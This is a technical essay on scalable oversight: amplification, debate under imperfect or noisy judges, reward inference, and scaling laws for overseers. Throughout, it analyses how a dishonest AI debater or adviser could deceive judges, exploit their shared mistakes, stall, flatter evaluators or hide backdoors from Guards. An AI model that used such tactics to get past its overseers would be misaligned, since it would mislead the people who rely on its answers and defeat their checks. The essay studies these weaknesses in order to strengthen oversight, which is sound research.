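Christiano pointed out in 2016 that if a group of agents fails whenever one member does, then building groups out of groups quickly pushes the chance of failure towards one, even if it starts exponentially small. He called the remedy *reliability amplification*. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an explainer that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as turning agents that answer correctly, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right with arbitrarily high probability. In the tree above, each node would need a majority vote of 27 independent copies of such an agent for the whole tree to be right 90% of the time (own calculation).

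His own failure model concerns bad intentions more than wrong answers. Whatever the question, an agent is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and works against its user with probability ε. The construction draws three agents from this distribution. They talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable. The group carries out the proposal with the most votes and breaks ties at random.

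With ε at 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad about 0.03% of the time, which is rare enough to ignore. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time. If the two good agents couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group would choose the bad proposal in a third of those cases, and its failure rate would stay at about 1%. If they chose the bad proposal only one time in ten, the failure rate would drop to about 0.3% (own calculations). The method therefore depends on good agents recognising good proposals at least a little better than chance.

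Christiano conceded several limits:

- Good agents have to be able to agree. Suppose that a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and that an agent picks among them at random. If the agents with good answers can't settle on one of them, nothing marks out the bad answer, and the 1% risk remains.
- The three agents need roughly equal abilities. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others can propose something whose flaw they won't see.
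- Time spent discussing proposals is time not spent thinking about the problem, so the group becomes less capable as it becomes more reliable.
- A plan with many steps is harder to protect than a single decision. If the group adopts one agent's plan and that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue.

He thought that alternating the two kinds of amplification would plausibly, though not certainly, improve both capability and reliability. He wrote that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could cause the whole approach of building a strong agent from weak ones to fail.

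The assumption of independent failures is easy to overlook. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates reliability amplification with three instances of the same language model that analyse a patient's symptoms "independently of each other". They are independent in that none sees the others' diagnoses. But if the model has learned a false fact about a drug, all three will probably repeat it, and the vote will be unanimous.

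Later work on combining models makes the requirement explicit. The method in the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* tolerates an adversary who controls fewer than half of the models, and it may decline to answer. Its guarantees depend on how much the good models overlap in the probabilities they give to possible outputs. The speaker has no answer to how one gets good models. That is the central difficulty for amplification, because a flaw in H is present in every copy, so there are no good copies to outvote the flawed ones.

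### Security amplification

Christiano treated failures that depend on the question as a separate problem. A clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the group's work, and ten copies of him who read the same argument would all do the same. He called such an input an *attack*, and he called the task of making a group harder to attack than its members *security amplification*.

The idea is to keep complicated inputs away from people. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity $k_A$, and the group can break any question into pieces of complexity at most $k_0$, which is lower than $k_A$. Then no individual sees anything complex enough to contain an attack. Attacking the group would require a question that still works as an attack after being broken up, and Christiano hoped that repeating the construction would make such questions too complex for an attacker to produce.

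He suggested measuring a question's complexity by how likely a person would be to produce it if asked to pick a question at random. If that probability is $\mu(Q)$, the complexity is $k(Q)=-\log \mu(Q)$. A sub-question can be simpler than the question it came from because many questions lead to it. "When did this happen?" helps to settle both whether something caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 sub-questions, each sub-question must omit about five bits of information about the original.

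He estimated that ten people could test about two million random questions a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same of numbers like $10^{30}$. He also thought his definition of complexity was certainly not the right one.

Breaking up every question makes some tasks harder. Nobody in the group reads a whole French sentence, for example, so the group translates worse than one bilingual person would and may end up consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted that his method in effect replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to about the billion most common queries. He accepted that some problems would be beyond any group of these overseers, including some that individual people can solve, and left open whether such groups could otherwise become arbitrarily capable.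 He also conceded that a group may do harm even when all its members mean well, for instance if some work out what the user values and others pursue it mechanically.

Security amplification assumes that people fail on complicated inputs and can be trusted with simple ones. This is reasonable for manipulation, which usually takes more than a few words, but much less so for mistaken beliefs. "Does it matter if a third of the participants drop out?" is a short and common question, and the rater in the caffeine review gets it wrong. If a tree of such raters breaks a long argument into questions like this one, the raters who answer them will make the same mistake.

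### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the best-known critique of this programme in 2018. He mainly argued that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. Good people could operate the individual elements of a computer without anybody knowing what the program does, and their goodness would not affect its output.

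Yudkowsky applied this to a tree of people who each work for one day. If they started out knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, he didn't see how the tree could invent an advanced optimisation method that requires calculus, unless the people were blindly carrying out some larger program. In that case, they couldn't judge whether the program was using the method for good or bad ends.

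Christiano replied that misaligned behaviour arises from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine the agents without introducing any, and repeat. He said he had never argued that good parts make a good whole, and he agreed that well-meaning agents could together carry out harmful optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was over whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on concrete tasks.

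Yudkowsky also considered inexact copies. He valued the idea that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as the original. But an imitation that merely passes for human when people inspect it could have any fault they can't detect. These faults might build up, because training also has to imitate groups of imitations.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He expected the copies to "mess up all over the place" and wanted to arrange things so that incompetence wouldn't make them dangerous. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a similar answer to the worry that an instruction passed down through 100 assistants will be badly distorted. It accepts that this would happen by default and proposes training each assistant to check with its overseer whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of.

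These replies are more convincing about avoiding catastrophe than about giving accurate answers. An assistant that asks when in doubt may well avoid disasters, but it won't ask about a mistaken belief that it and its overseer both hold with confidence, and the tree will still return the wrong answer. Christiano called all the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate, and neither claimed the method was finished.

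### Why amplification has no soundness theorem like debate's

If H makes no mistakes, amplification can solve the problems that debate can. A tree can decide whether some x has a given property by asking separately about the x's that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1, and answering yes if either reply is yes. For a claim about all y, it answers yes only if both replies are yes. With enough levels, a tree can solve every problem in PSPACE this way (own derivation).

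In debate, soundness covers any strategy the liar might use, because an honest opponent has a reason to expose the lie. In amplification, a copy of X answers each sub-question and no opponent challenges the answer. Christiano and colleagues call this the largest conceptual difference between the two methods. If X returns a false but plausible reply, H has to notice the error by herself. A guarantee for amplification therefore has to assume that X's replies are good.

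With that assumption, a simple induction is available. Let h be the chance that H mishandles a question even though all the replies she got were right, and let t be the chance that training introduces a new error when X learns the team's answer. If $e_n$ is the chance that X is wrong on a question with n levels below it, and each question has three sub-questions, then

$$e_0\le h+t,\qquad e_{n+1}\le h+t+3e_n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n\le \frac{3^{n+1}-1}{2}\,(h+t).$$

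For five levels, the bound on the probability of a wrong answer is $364(h+t)$. It doesn't require errors to be independent, but it guarantees nothing once $h+t$ exceeds about 0.27%. To guarantee a correct answer 90% of the time, people and training together could introduce at most one error in 3,640 questions (own derivation). A human expert is unlikely to be that accurate on questions that call for judgment.

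Errors that occur at random each time the judge is asked do less damage in debate than in amplification, because she rules only once. At an error rate of 1%, she gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time, whereas the amplification tree fails 97% of the time. Much of that advantage disappears if she always gets the same questions wrong. There is a 91% chance that she is wrong about at least one of the 243 questions at the bottom of the tree (own calculation), and a debater who can predict her errors may be able to steer the dispute to such a question.

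### Errors that training adds

The term t in the bound stands for a source of error that HCH doesn't have. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level shallower, because it needed several correct replies at once. The curriculum moved on to larger problems once X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. Training still succeeded, because the algorithm kept supplying correct decompositions and X made mistakes less often as it trained.

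If a real person took the algorithm's place, training would affect her random errors and her consistent errors differently. If H gives the right answer 99 times in 100 and errs at random otherwise, a model that learns her most common answer will be more accurate than she is. If she always gives the same wrong answer, the model will learn it, and better training will make the model repeat her mistake more reliably. The same is true of H′, the network that learns to stand in for her.

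Training also measures average performance over some set of questions. Christiano and colleagues note that the designer would be responsible for choosing this set, which has to include every sub-question that comes up along the way as well as the questions people care about. If a kind of sub-question is rare in training but many answers depend on it, X can have a low average error and still get a large share of the final answers wrong.

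*Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that imitation might lose many small details over 100 rounds. It says that most of the assurance is supposed to come from the person and her existing assistants, who question the new model about its reasoning, occasionally check its justifications in great depth, and penalise it severely for anything that looks subversive. The FAQ says it is critically important that the overseer can evaluate those justifications extremely thoroughly, which again requires a judge whose mistakes the model cannot exploit.

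## A judge who weighs evidence imperfectly

In the debate and amplification models so far, the judge's answer is either right or wrong. A person who has just read an argument about the caffeine report will probably feel only fairly sure of her answer, and how sure depends on which facts she heard and how much weight she gave them. Some models represent this degree of confidence. Their judge may reason perfectly from a one-sided selection of facts, or compare both sides and still sometimes choose the worse one.

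### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define a *debate game* in which both debaters see a world drawn from a probability distribution. Each debater picks an answer to the question, and they take turns making arguments. The judge then makes one check on the world, and the debaters receive zero-sum rewards. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher reward. A debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to an outcome with no error.

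Their simplest version is *feature debate*. The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. Each argument reveals one feature. The debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise the liar. After N turns each, the judge's estimate is

$$\hat f=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,f \mid \text{revealed features}\,],$$

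the average of f over all the worlds that fit what she has heard. A debater who answered $a_1$ against an opponent's $a_2$ receives $|\hat f-a_2|-|\hat f-a_1|$, so each debater wants the estimate to end up near their own answer.

This judge is better than any person in most respects, because she knows the true distribution of worlds and calculates without mistakes. But according to a footnote, she treats the revealed facts as if they had reached her independently, and ignores that the debaters picked them to win.

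Suppose study 212 in the caffeine review is sound only if it passes ten checks, and that studies pass each check 80% of the time, independently (my own example, adapted from one of Kovařík and Carey's). The study in fact passes all ten. Before the debate, the judge gives it a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of being sound. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater reveals five passed checks, which raises her estimate to $0.8^5$, or 33%. The opponent spends his turns on facts unrelated to the study, so her estimate stays at 33%. Optimal debaters can foresee this, so both give 33% as their opening answer.

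Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs many facts and the other only has to avoid helping. They prove that debate promotes truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal, because either debater can then show the judge all of them. With one more feature, this result can fail. In their worst case, a claim is true only if N + 1 features all equal exactly 1, when each could have been any number between 0 and 1. The judge considers the claim practically impossible until she has seen every feature. The honest debater can reveal only N of them and the opponent won't reveal the last, so she ends up completely wrong about a true claim.

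A judge who allowed for strategic selection would do much better with study 212. If the study had failed a check, the opponent would have revealed it and her estimate would have dropped to zero. He had five chances and talked about something else, so she could conclude the study passes all ten checks (own analysis). This only works if she is sure the opponent knows all the facts and is trying to win. If he is less capable than the honest debater, or if the two are colluding, his silence is weak evidence that the study passes.

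### Swings, stalling and the last word

On some questions, the judge changes her mind with every new fact. Suppose the answer is yes if an odd number of seven features equal 1. Each feature has only a 1% chance of equaling 1, but in this case all seven do. After hearing about one of them, the judge is 94% sure that the answer is yes. After the second, she is 95% sure that it is no, and after the third, she is 96% sure that it is yes (own calculation). She is confident each time because she expects the remaining features to be 0. If the debaters have three turns each, whoever speaks last can choose the verdict, either by revealing another feature that equals 1 or by mentioning something irrelevant.

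A dishonest debater can also stall. He might point out that the control group in study 212 drank tea, which seems to invalidate the study until the honest debater shows that the tea was caffeine-free. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, the judge gives such a problem practically no chance beforehand, so it doesn't affect her estimate until someone raises it. Her estimate then falls to zero, because she thinks the innocent explanation is just as unlikely, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that explanation. If each objection takes several facts to explain, a few objections can use up all his turns.

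Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for some of these failures by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If optimal debaters bring the judge to estimates that differ by δ in the two orders, the possible error is at least δ/2. A large difference is therefore a bad sign, but a small one does not rule out a large error. In the example of the ten checks, the judge ends at 33% whoever speaks first, which is 67 points from the truth.

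### Many weak facts against a few strong ones

Debate does better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence about the claim, like the answers of unrelated respondents to a survey. If the judge expresses her belief as odds, each fact then multiplies those odds by a fixed factor. Each debater should reveal the strongest facts on their own side, and the speaking order makes no difference.

A short debate can still favour the wrong side. Suppose 30 facts support a true claim and each doubles its odds, while five facts count against it and each divides the odds by eight, which is three halvings. The judge starts at even odds. All 35 facts together favour the claim by 30 − 15 = 15 doublings. The table shows what she believes after debates of different lengths (own calculation).

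| Turns per debater | Doublings for the claim | Halvings against it | Final belief in the true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 3% |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 99.997% |

Scientific questions often look like this, with many modest studies on one side and a few striking anecdotes on the other. Kovařík and Carey show how the judge could notice the danger. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first and she knows how many relevant facts exist, she can bound the effect of those she hasn't heard. After five turns each, 25 facts remain. The honest side's latest fact doubled the odds, so the rest could double them up to 25 more times, more than enough to overturn her verdict.

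They also study debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, and the features matter less and less further down the list. The judge then gets close to the truth long before she knows everything. After 91 turns each, her error is below 0.1% of the most that the answer could vary. (This is an own calculation from a late step in their proof. The bound they state is too strong for short debates, because the final simplification contains a slip.)

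### A biased starting point and biased weights

Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but they suggest modelling one as a judge who starts from a distribution $\tilde\pi$ that differs from the true one and updates it correctly. Their framework implies that once she has heard every feature that f depends on, her estimate equals f, whatever distribution she started from, provided she hadn't ruled out the truth. A biased starting point therefore does harm only in debates that end before that point (own analysis).

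The same is true in the example with 30 weak facts, where four extra facts on the honest side make up for a judge who starts with a 10% belief in the claim instead of 50%. A judge who gives facts the wrong weight is harder to help. Suppose she counts each supporting fact as half a doubling of the odds and each opposing fact at full strength. After hearing all the evidence, she is at 50% when she should be almost certain (own calculation). More arguments correct a prejudice about the conclusion, but not one about what counts as evidence. Belief bias, which worried Irving and colleagues, is of the second kind.

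Feature debate also assumes that the judge can and will check a disputed fact. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a reason to doubt this, at least for AI judges. In two of the five pairings of debater and judge models it tested, the judge checked answers much less often once a critic joined the exchange. In those pairings, the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, and debate brought no benefit.

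### The Boltzmann-rational judge

Researchers often model an imperfect chooser without describing how she reasons. They assume that she tends to pick the better option and errs more often when the options are close. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two debaters' cases. A *Boltzmann-rational* judge declares A the winner with probability

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(q_A-q_B)}}.$$

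The parameter β measures how sensitive the judge is to the difference in quality between two cases. As β goes to zero, her choice becomes random, and as it goes to infinity, she always picks the better case unless the two are equal. In between, she is more accurate when the difference is larger, so a blatant lie is less likely to win than a subtle one.

The table assumes that the honest case is better by one unit and that the noise in each verdict is independent. The last column gives the number of verdicts needed for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time (own calculations).

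| β | Honest side wins one verdict | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 270 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 |

This noise is fairly harmless if it depends only on the true gap in quality. Consider a debate in which the players alternate, see everything and leave nothing to chance. Each complete transcript has a quality gap d, and A's chance of winning is some increasing function g(d). A prefers transcripts with a larger d, and B prefers a smaller d, just as they would if the reward were d itself. Working backwards from the last move gives the same best moves as before:

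$$\max_{x_1}\min_{x_2}\cdots\, g(d)=g\Big(\max_{x_1}\min_{x_2}\cdots\, d\Big).$$

The equation holds for every β above zero (own analysis), but noise slows training. At β = 0.2, a debater who makes the best possible case wins 55% of the time instead of always, so the developer needs many more debates to learn which arguments are good. One advantage of the noise is that it gives the honest debater a reason to make the case as clear as possible, whereas a perfect judge rewards a narrow win as much as a decisive one.

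The argument fails when luck or random play affects the result, because debaters then care about the average of g(d), and averaging can change how their options rank. Suppose a debater can make a careful claim that always beats the opponent's by 0.1, or a bold one that beats it by 3 four times in five and loses by 3 otherwise. With a perfect judge, the careful claim wins every time and the bold one wins 80% of the time. With a noisy judge (β = 2), the careful claim wins only 55% of the time and the bold one still wins 80% (own calculation), so the debater does better with the bold claim.

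Debaters are likely to play randomly in practice. In a debate game, they choose their answers simultaneously, and in many such games the best strategy is to randomise. Training can have a similar effect. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times while they learn. Its guarantees apply to the players' average behaviour over all rounds, which is a mixture of strategies.

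### When persuasion also counts

A judge may also respond to features of a case that have nothing to do with its truth, such as confidence, fluency or a good story. Let Δq be the honest debater's advantage in quality and Δs the advantage in persuasiveness, which can be negative. If γ is the weight the judge gives to persuasiveness, then

$$P(\text{honest side wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\,\Delta q+\gamma\,\Delta s)}}.$$

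With β = 2 and a quality advantage of 1, the honest side wins 88% of the time. If the liar is more persuasive by 3 units and γ = 1, the exponent changes from −2 to +1, and the honest side wins only 27% of the time. A majority vote lowers that rate further, as it does on any question that misleads most judges. With eleven such judges who otherwise err independently, the honest side wins about 5% of the time (own calculations).

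The debaters' best strategy also changes, because they now try to maximise βq + γs instead of q. A debater gains by giving up a unit of quality if that adds more than β/γ units of persuasiveness, which is two units here. If each further unit given up also adds more than two, the best strategy is to distort as much as possible, and a more skilful debater will distort more.

The reversal depends on the liar having more persuasive material. If both debaters can polish their arguments equally well, Δs is zero and the judge's preference for polish does no harm. The liar gains an advantage when the truth is complicated or unwelcome, because the liar can invent a simpler story and the honest debater can't. On some questions the honest debater may have the advantage, since a true account is easier to keep consistent. Only experiments can show how large these advantages are with real judges.

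### Learning what the judge values

Developers don't observe quality directly. They fit a model to people's choices and train an AI system on the qualities the model infers, usually assuming that the people are Boltzmann-rational. If the developer leaves out persuasion, the inferred quality comes out as

$$\hat q=q+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,s.$$

In the example, the honest answer is truly better by 1, but the fitted model scores it as worse by 0.5, no matter how many verdicts the developer collects. If the liar's persuasive advantage were 0.3 instead of 3, the model would score the honest answer as better by 0.85, which is close enough for most purposes (own calculations).

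To correct for persuasion, the developer can add it to the model and estimate γ, but this requires information beyond the verdicts, because a model with no bias and an inferred quality of q + γs/β fits every verdict exactly as well as the true model does. The developer could use pairs of answers that present the same content in plain and persuasive versions, but someone has to decide that the two versions are equally good (own analysis).

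Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which captures what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. So even an observer who knows her behaviour perfectly can't separate her wants from her biases. An AI system acting on this evidence could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

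Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find out what the judge wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior, because several absurd explanations are among the simplest. She might want nothing and just happen to behave as she does. She might want exactly what she does at every moment, with no further goal, or she might hate everything she does and always pick what she likes least. They also argue that for any sensible account of a person, there is another of about the same complexity in which she wants the exact opposite. Parts of their argument are only semi-formal, because they measure complexity using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

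They conclude that the observer must add *normative assumptions* about what counts as a bias, which can't come from observation. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For oversight, a plausible assumption might be that a judge doesn't really value confident wording and would discount it if someone pointed it out.

A slightly wrong model of the human can lead to badly wrong inferred values, depending on where the errors fall. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that the true human can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one while the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters exceeds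 half of its largest possible value. This holds for any set of observations if the person chooses from a continuous range of actions.

They also give a condition that rules this out. Roughly, as an option becomes more valuable to the person, her preference for it must not first fall and then rise again. More exactly, the logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downwards as a function of the reward parameters θ, by at least some constant c. The expected squared error then satisfies

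$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behaviour. The average on the right covers the situations s that the person actually meets. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. In simple grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with one derived from real players, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

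Hong and colleagues think the bad case is unlikely in practice, because their proof requires the person's oddities to occur at exactly the actions in the data. That is reasonable for someone steering a lunar lander but less reassuring for a judge in a debate, because trained debaters influence which comparisons she sees and gain by finding the ones she gets wrong. The good bound averages over the situations that occurred when the developer collected the data, and a debater trained against the resulting model may steer the debate towards other situations (own analysis).

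*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that larger mistakes about the human can badly harm inference. Assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference "tremendously" when the simulated person was irrational in some other way, such as caring only about the near future. Modeling the right form of irrationality often gave much better results, even when its strength was wrong. For oversight, this suggests that a model of the judge with a rough persuasion term would be much better than one with none, provided the developer has comparisons that can be used to estimate that term.

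### Competing advisers and a noisy user

In one model of competing AI advisers, noise in the human's choice helps the proof. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) considers a user, Alice, who consults several AI systems made by different companies. Each company has its own goals and decides in advance how its system will talk to her. The companies care about what Alice does, rather than about winning an argument as debaters do.

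The central assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' goals comes within ε of Alice's own, up to a constant. For example, a doctor might consult several medical AI systems, each with the goal of helping the patient but also a preference for one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has a system in the market, these preferences cancel out in the average, so no individual system has to be trustworthy.

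The proof uses the way a perfectly aligned adviser would talk to Alice. In equilibrium, no company can gain by switching to it. Suppose Alice would behave the same way whichever company switched. The companies' losses from the switch then average out to roughly Alice's own loss, so she can't gain much either. Her expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could give her.

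The condition that it doesn't matter who switches is hard to meet if Alice always picks the option that looks best, because a tiny difference in her beliefs could then change her decision completely. Collina and colleagues therefore study a version in which she uses the Boltzmann rule, which economists call *quantal response*, with sharpness λ, so small differences in belief cause only small changes in behaviour. The noise lowers her utility by at most $\ln|\mathcal A|/\lambda$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of options. Raising λ shrinks this loss, but another term in the bound grows exponentially with λ times a measure of her remaining uncertainty.

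Only Alice's final choice is noisy. She reports her beliefs honestly, knows the true prior distribution and updates on every message without error. The proof also needs her information and the AI systems' information to overlap in a particular way. Even under these assumptions, with two options and a perfect average of goals, guaranteeing her a loss of no more than 0.5 would take about $4\times10^{19}$ rounds of conversation (own calculation from the theorem's bound). Real conversations may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

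A third, more practical result is that if Alice evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one, she gets within 2ε of the aligned adviser in every equilibrium, without any condition on how information overlaps. The proof assumes that she evaluates the systems correctly, but a small change allows for errors. If her estimate of each system's value to her is off by at most η, even in a consistent direction, she loses at most twice the larger of ε and η (own derivation). For example, if η is 0.05 and ε is no larger, she loses at most 0.1. Keeping η small is hard when a system could flatter her during the evaluation.

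Collina and colleagues tested the assumption about averages with language models. They took one model's ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios as Alice's values and generated 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. With real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71%. A simple average did poorly, so the weights matter, although the theorem requires only that good weights exist. No weighting can remove a flaw that all the systems share. For example, if every company profits when Alice spends more time with its product, every average will include a preference for her spending more time.

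### Ratings for judges and deceivers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the logistic curve to the overseer's own ability. They describe oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, and the Guard wins with probability

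$$P(\text{Guard wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with β set to about 0.0058 per rating point. A 400-point lead means the Guard wins ten games for each one it loses. Engels and colleagues assume that a player's skill in a particular game stays flat at low general ability, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again once the player can't improve further.

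They fitted these lines to language models in four games. In debate, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability. On another question set, capability made little difference in either role. In a game where the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program, more capable models gained more as Houdinis than as Guards.

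They then asked whether a chain of overseers could control a system far more capable than the first overseer. Each model in the chain checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer if it passes, and every check has to succeed. Adding more checks makes each one easier but adds chances to fail. If Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, a single check succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two checks 58%, and a chain of four 52% (own calculation from their formula).

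For a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the fitted lines give success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape. Debate has the highest rate only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, and the chain does barely better than that.

Engels and colleagues set aside the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. This is the persuasion term that can reverse the outcome. A single rating also doesn't show which topics a judge is weak on. If she catches 99% of lies on nine topics out of ten and 5% on the tenth, she catches almost 90% overall, which gives her a rating lead of about 374 points. But a liar who can choose the topic will deceive her 95% of the time (own calculation).

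## A judge whose answers are random

If the researcher behind the caffeine review asks a hundred people whether study 212 contains a clear methodological flaw, perhaps 75 will say yes and 25 no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this disagreement into their model of the judge. They also drop the 2018 theorem's assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. Their theorem tolerates noise well, but it requires surprisingly many human answers and gives little protection against a bias that the raters share.

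### Honest debaters with limited time

Under the 2018 definition, a set of rules could count as a success even if the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no trained model could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to win with little more work than the T steps it takes to run the researcher's procedure M once. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation. They call such a debate *doubly efficient* because the verifier must be fast too. The term comes from research on delegated computing, where a customer with a weak computer checks the work of an untrusted server.

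They also count how often the protocol needs a person. The debaters may query the oracle O as often as they like because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, each of their queries is only a prediction of what a human would say. Only the verifier's queries go to real people. After training, the protocol still runs but no longer involves people, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

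| | 2018 theorem | New theorem, fixed answers | New theorem, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | unlimited | T log T | K²T log T |
| Human judgments per debate | may grow with the task | constant | K² |

The table leaves out constant factors, which turn out to matter. K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, a simple protocol is enough. Alice describes the state of M's memory halfway through the computation, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 20 rounds, a dispute over a million steps shrinks to one step, which the verifier checks with at most one question to a person. But the verifier also has to read about 20 descriptions of M's memory, which could be long if M keeps notes on 400 studies.

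*Cross-examination* in its full form removes this drawback. It lets the verifier and the debaters question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, and it lets the verifier read only selected parts of the transcript. A developer can easily create a copy of a language model debater by querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. Copies make lying harder because their answers have to be consistent. If one copy of Alice says that she excluded study 212, another copy that is asked how many studies remain has to give a matching total without knowing what the first copy said.

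As in the 23-bit debate, Alice writes out every step and the verifier checks only the one that Bob disputes. The honest side always wins. If M rejects the claim, a transcript that ends in acceptance must contain an error, and Bob can find it by running M himself.

### Why random answers need a different protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of a random answer as the opinion of a randomly chosen person. Each person may hold a firm view, and the randomness comes from who is asked. Errors peculiar to one rater then become noise that is drawn anew for each answer, provided that the researcher doesn't answer every question herself.

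Random answers make it hard to say that a step is wrong. Suppose raters would call each of ten weak studies flawed 75% of the time, and Alice, who wants all ten in the review, writes "no flaw" for each. Raters give that answer 25% of the time, so Bob can't call any single entry an error, even though raters would give it for all ten studies only about once in a million attempts (own example).

The stochastic protocol therefore leaves the answers to chance. At each step of M, the debaters do the following:

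1. Alice states a probability $\hat p$ that the answer is yes. For a question of judgment, this is her prediction of how likely a random rater is to say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, using separate copies so that neither number can depend on the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most $\hat p$, the transcript records a yes, and otherwise a no.
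4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it, which he is supposed to do if $\hat p$ is wrong.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 that study 212 is flawed (own example). She and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1, and they keep only the part of the sum after the decimal point. If Alice chooses 0.62 and Bob chooses 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw. If Bob had chosen 0.31, the result would have been 0.93, and the transcript would have recorded no flaw. As long as one debater chooses uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other does, so a liar can't fix the outcome.

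If Bob never aborts, the verifier returns the last entry in the transcript, which is M's output, and nobody consults a person. If Bob aborts, the verifier ignores the rest of the debate and asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to $\hat p$; otherwise Bob wins.

In the caffeine example, Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. Bob aborts, and the verifier then asks raters about the flaw Alice described. She wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree it is there. The raters never see the other 399 studies.

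### Small errors that add up

A liar can still misstate the probabilities slightly. If Alice says 74.8% when the right figure is 75%, Bob can't prove the error without an enormous sample. One such error is harmless, but M may have thousands of steps, and Alice can skew the probabilities in the same direction at every step. The theorem therefore requires a limit on the combined effect of many small errors.

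Brown-Cohen and colleagues call M *K-Lipschitz* at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

$$\sup_x\big|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| \;<\; K\,\sup_z\big|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

The right side is the largest difference between the two oracles on any question z, and the left side is the largest resulting change in M's acceptance probability on any problem x. With K = 2, changing every answer probability by at most one percentage point changes M's acceptance probability by less than two points. Every procedure with T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but the theorem is useful only if K is much smaller than that.

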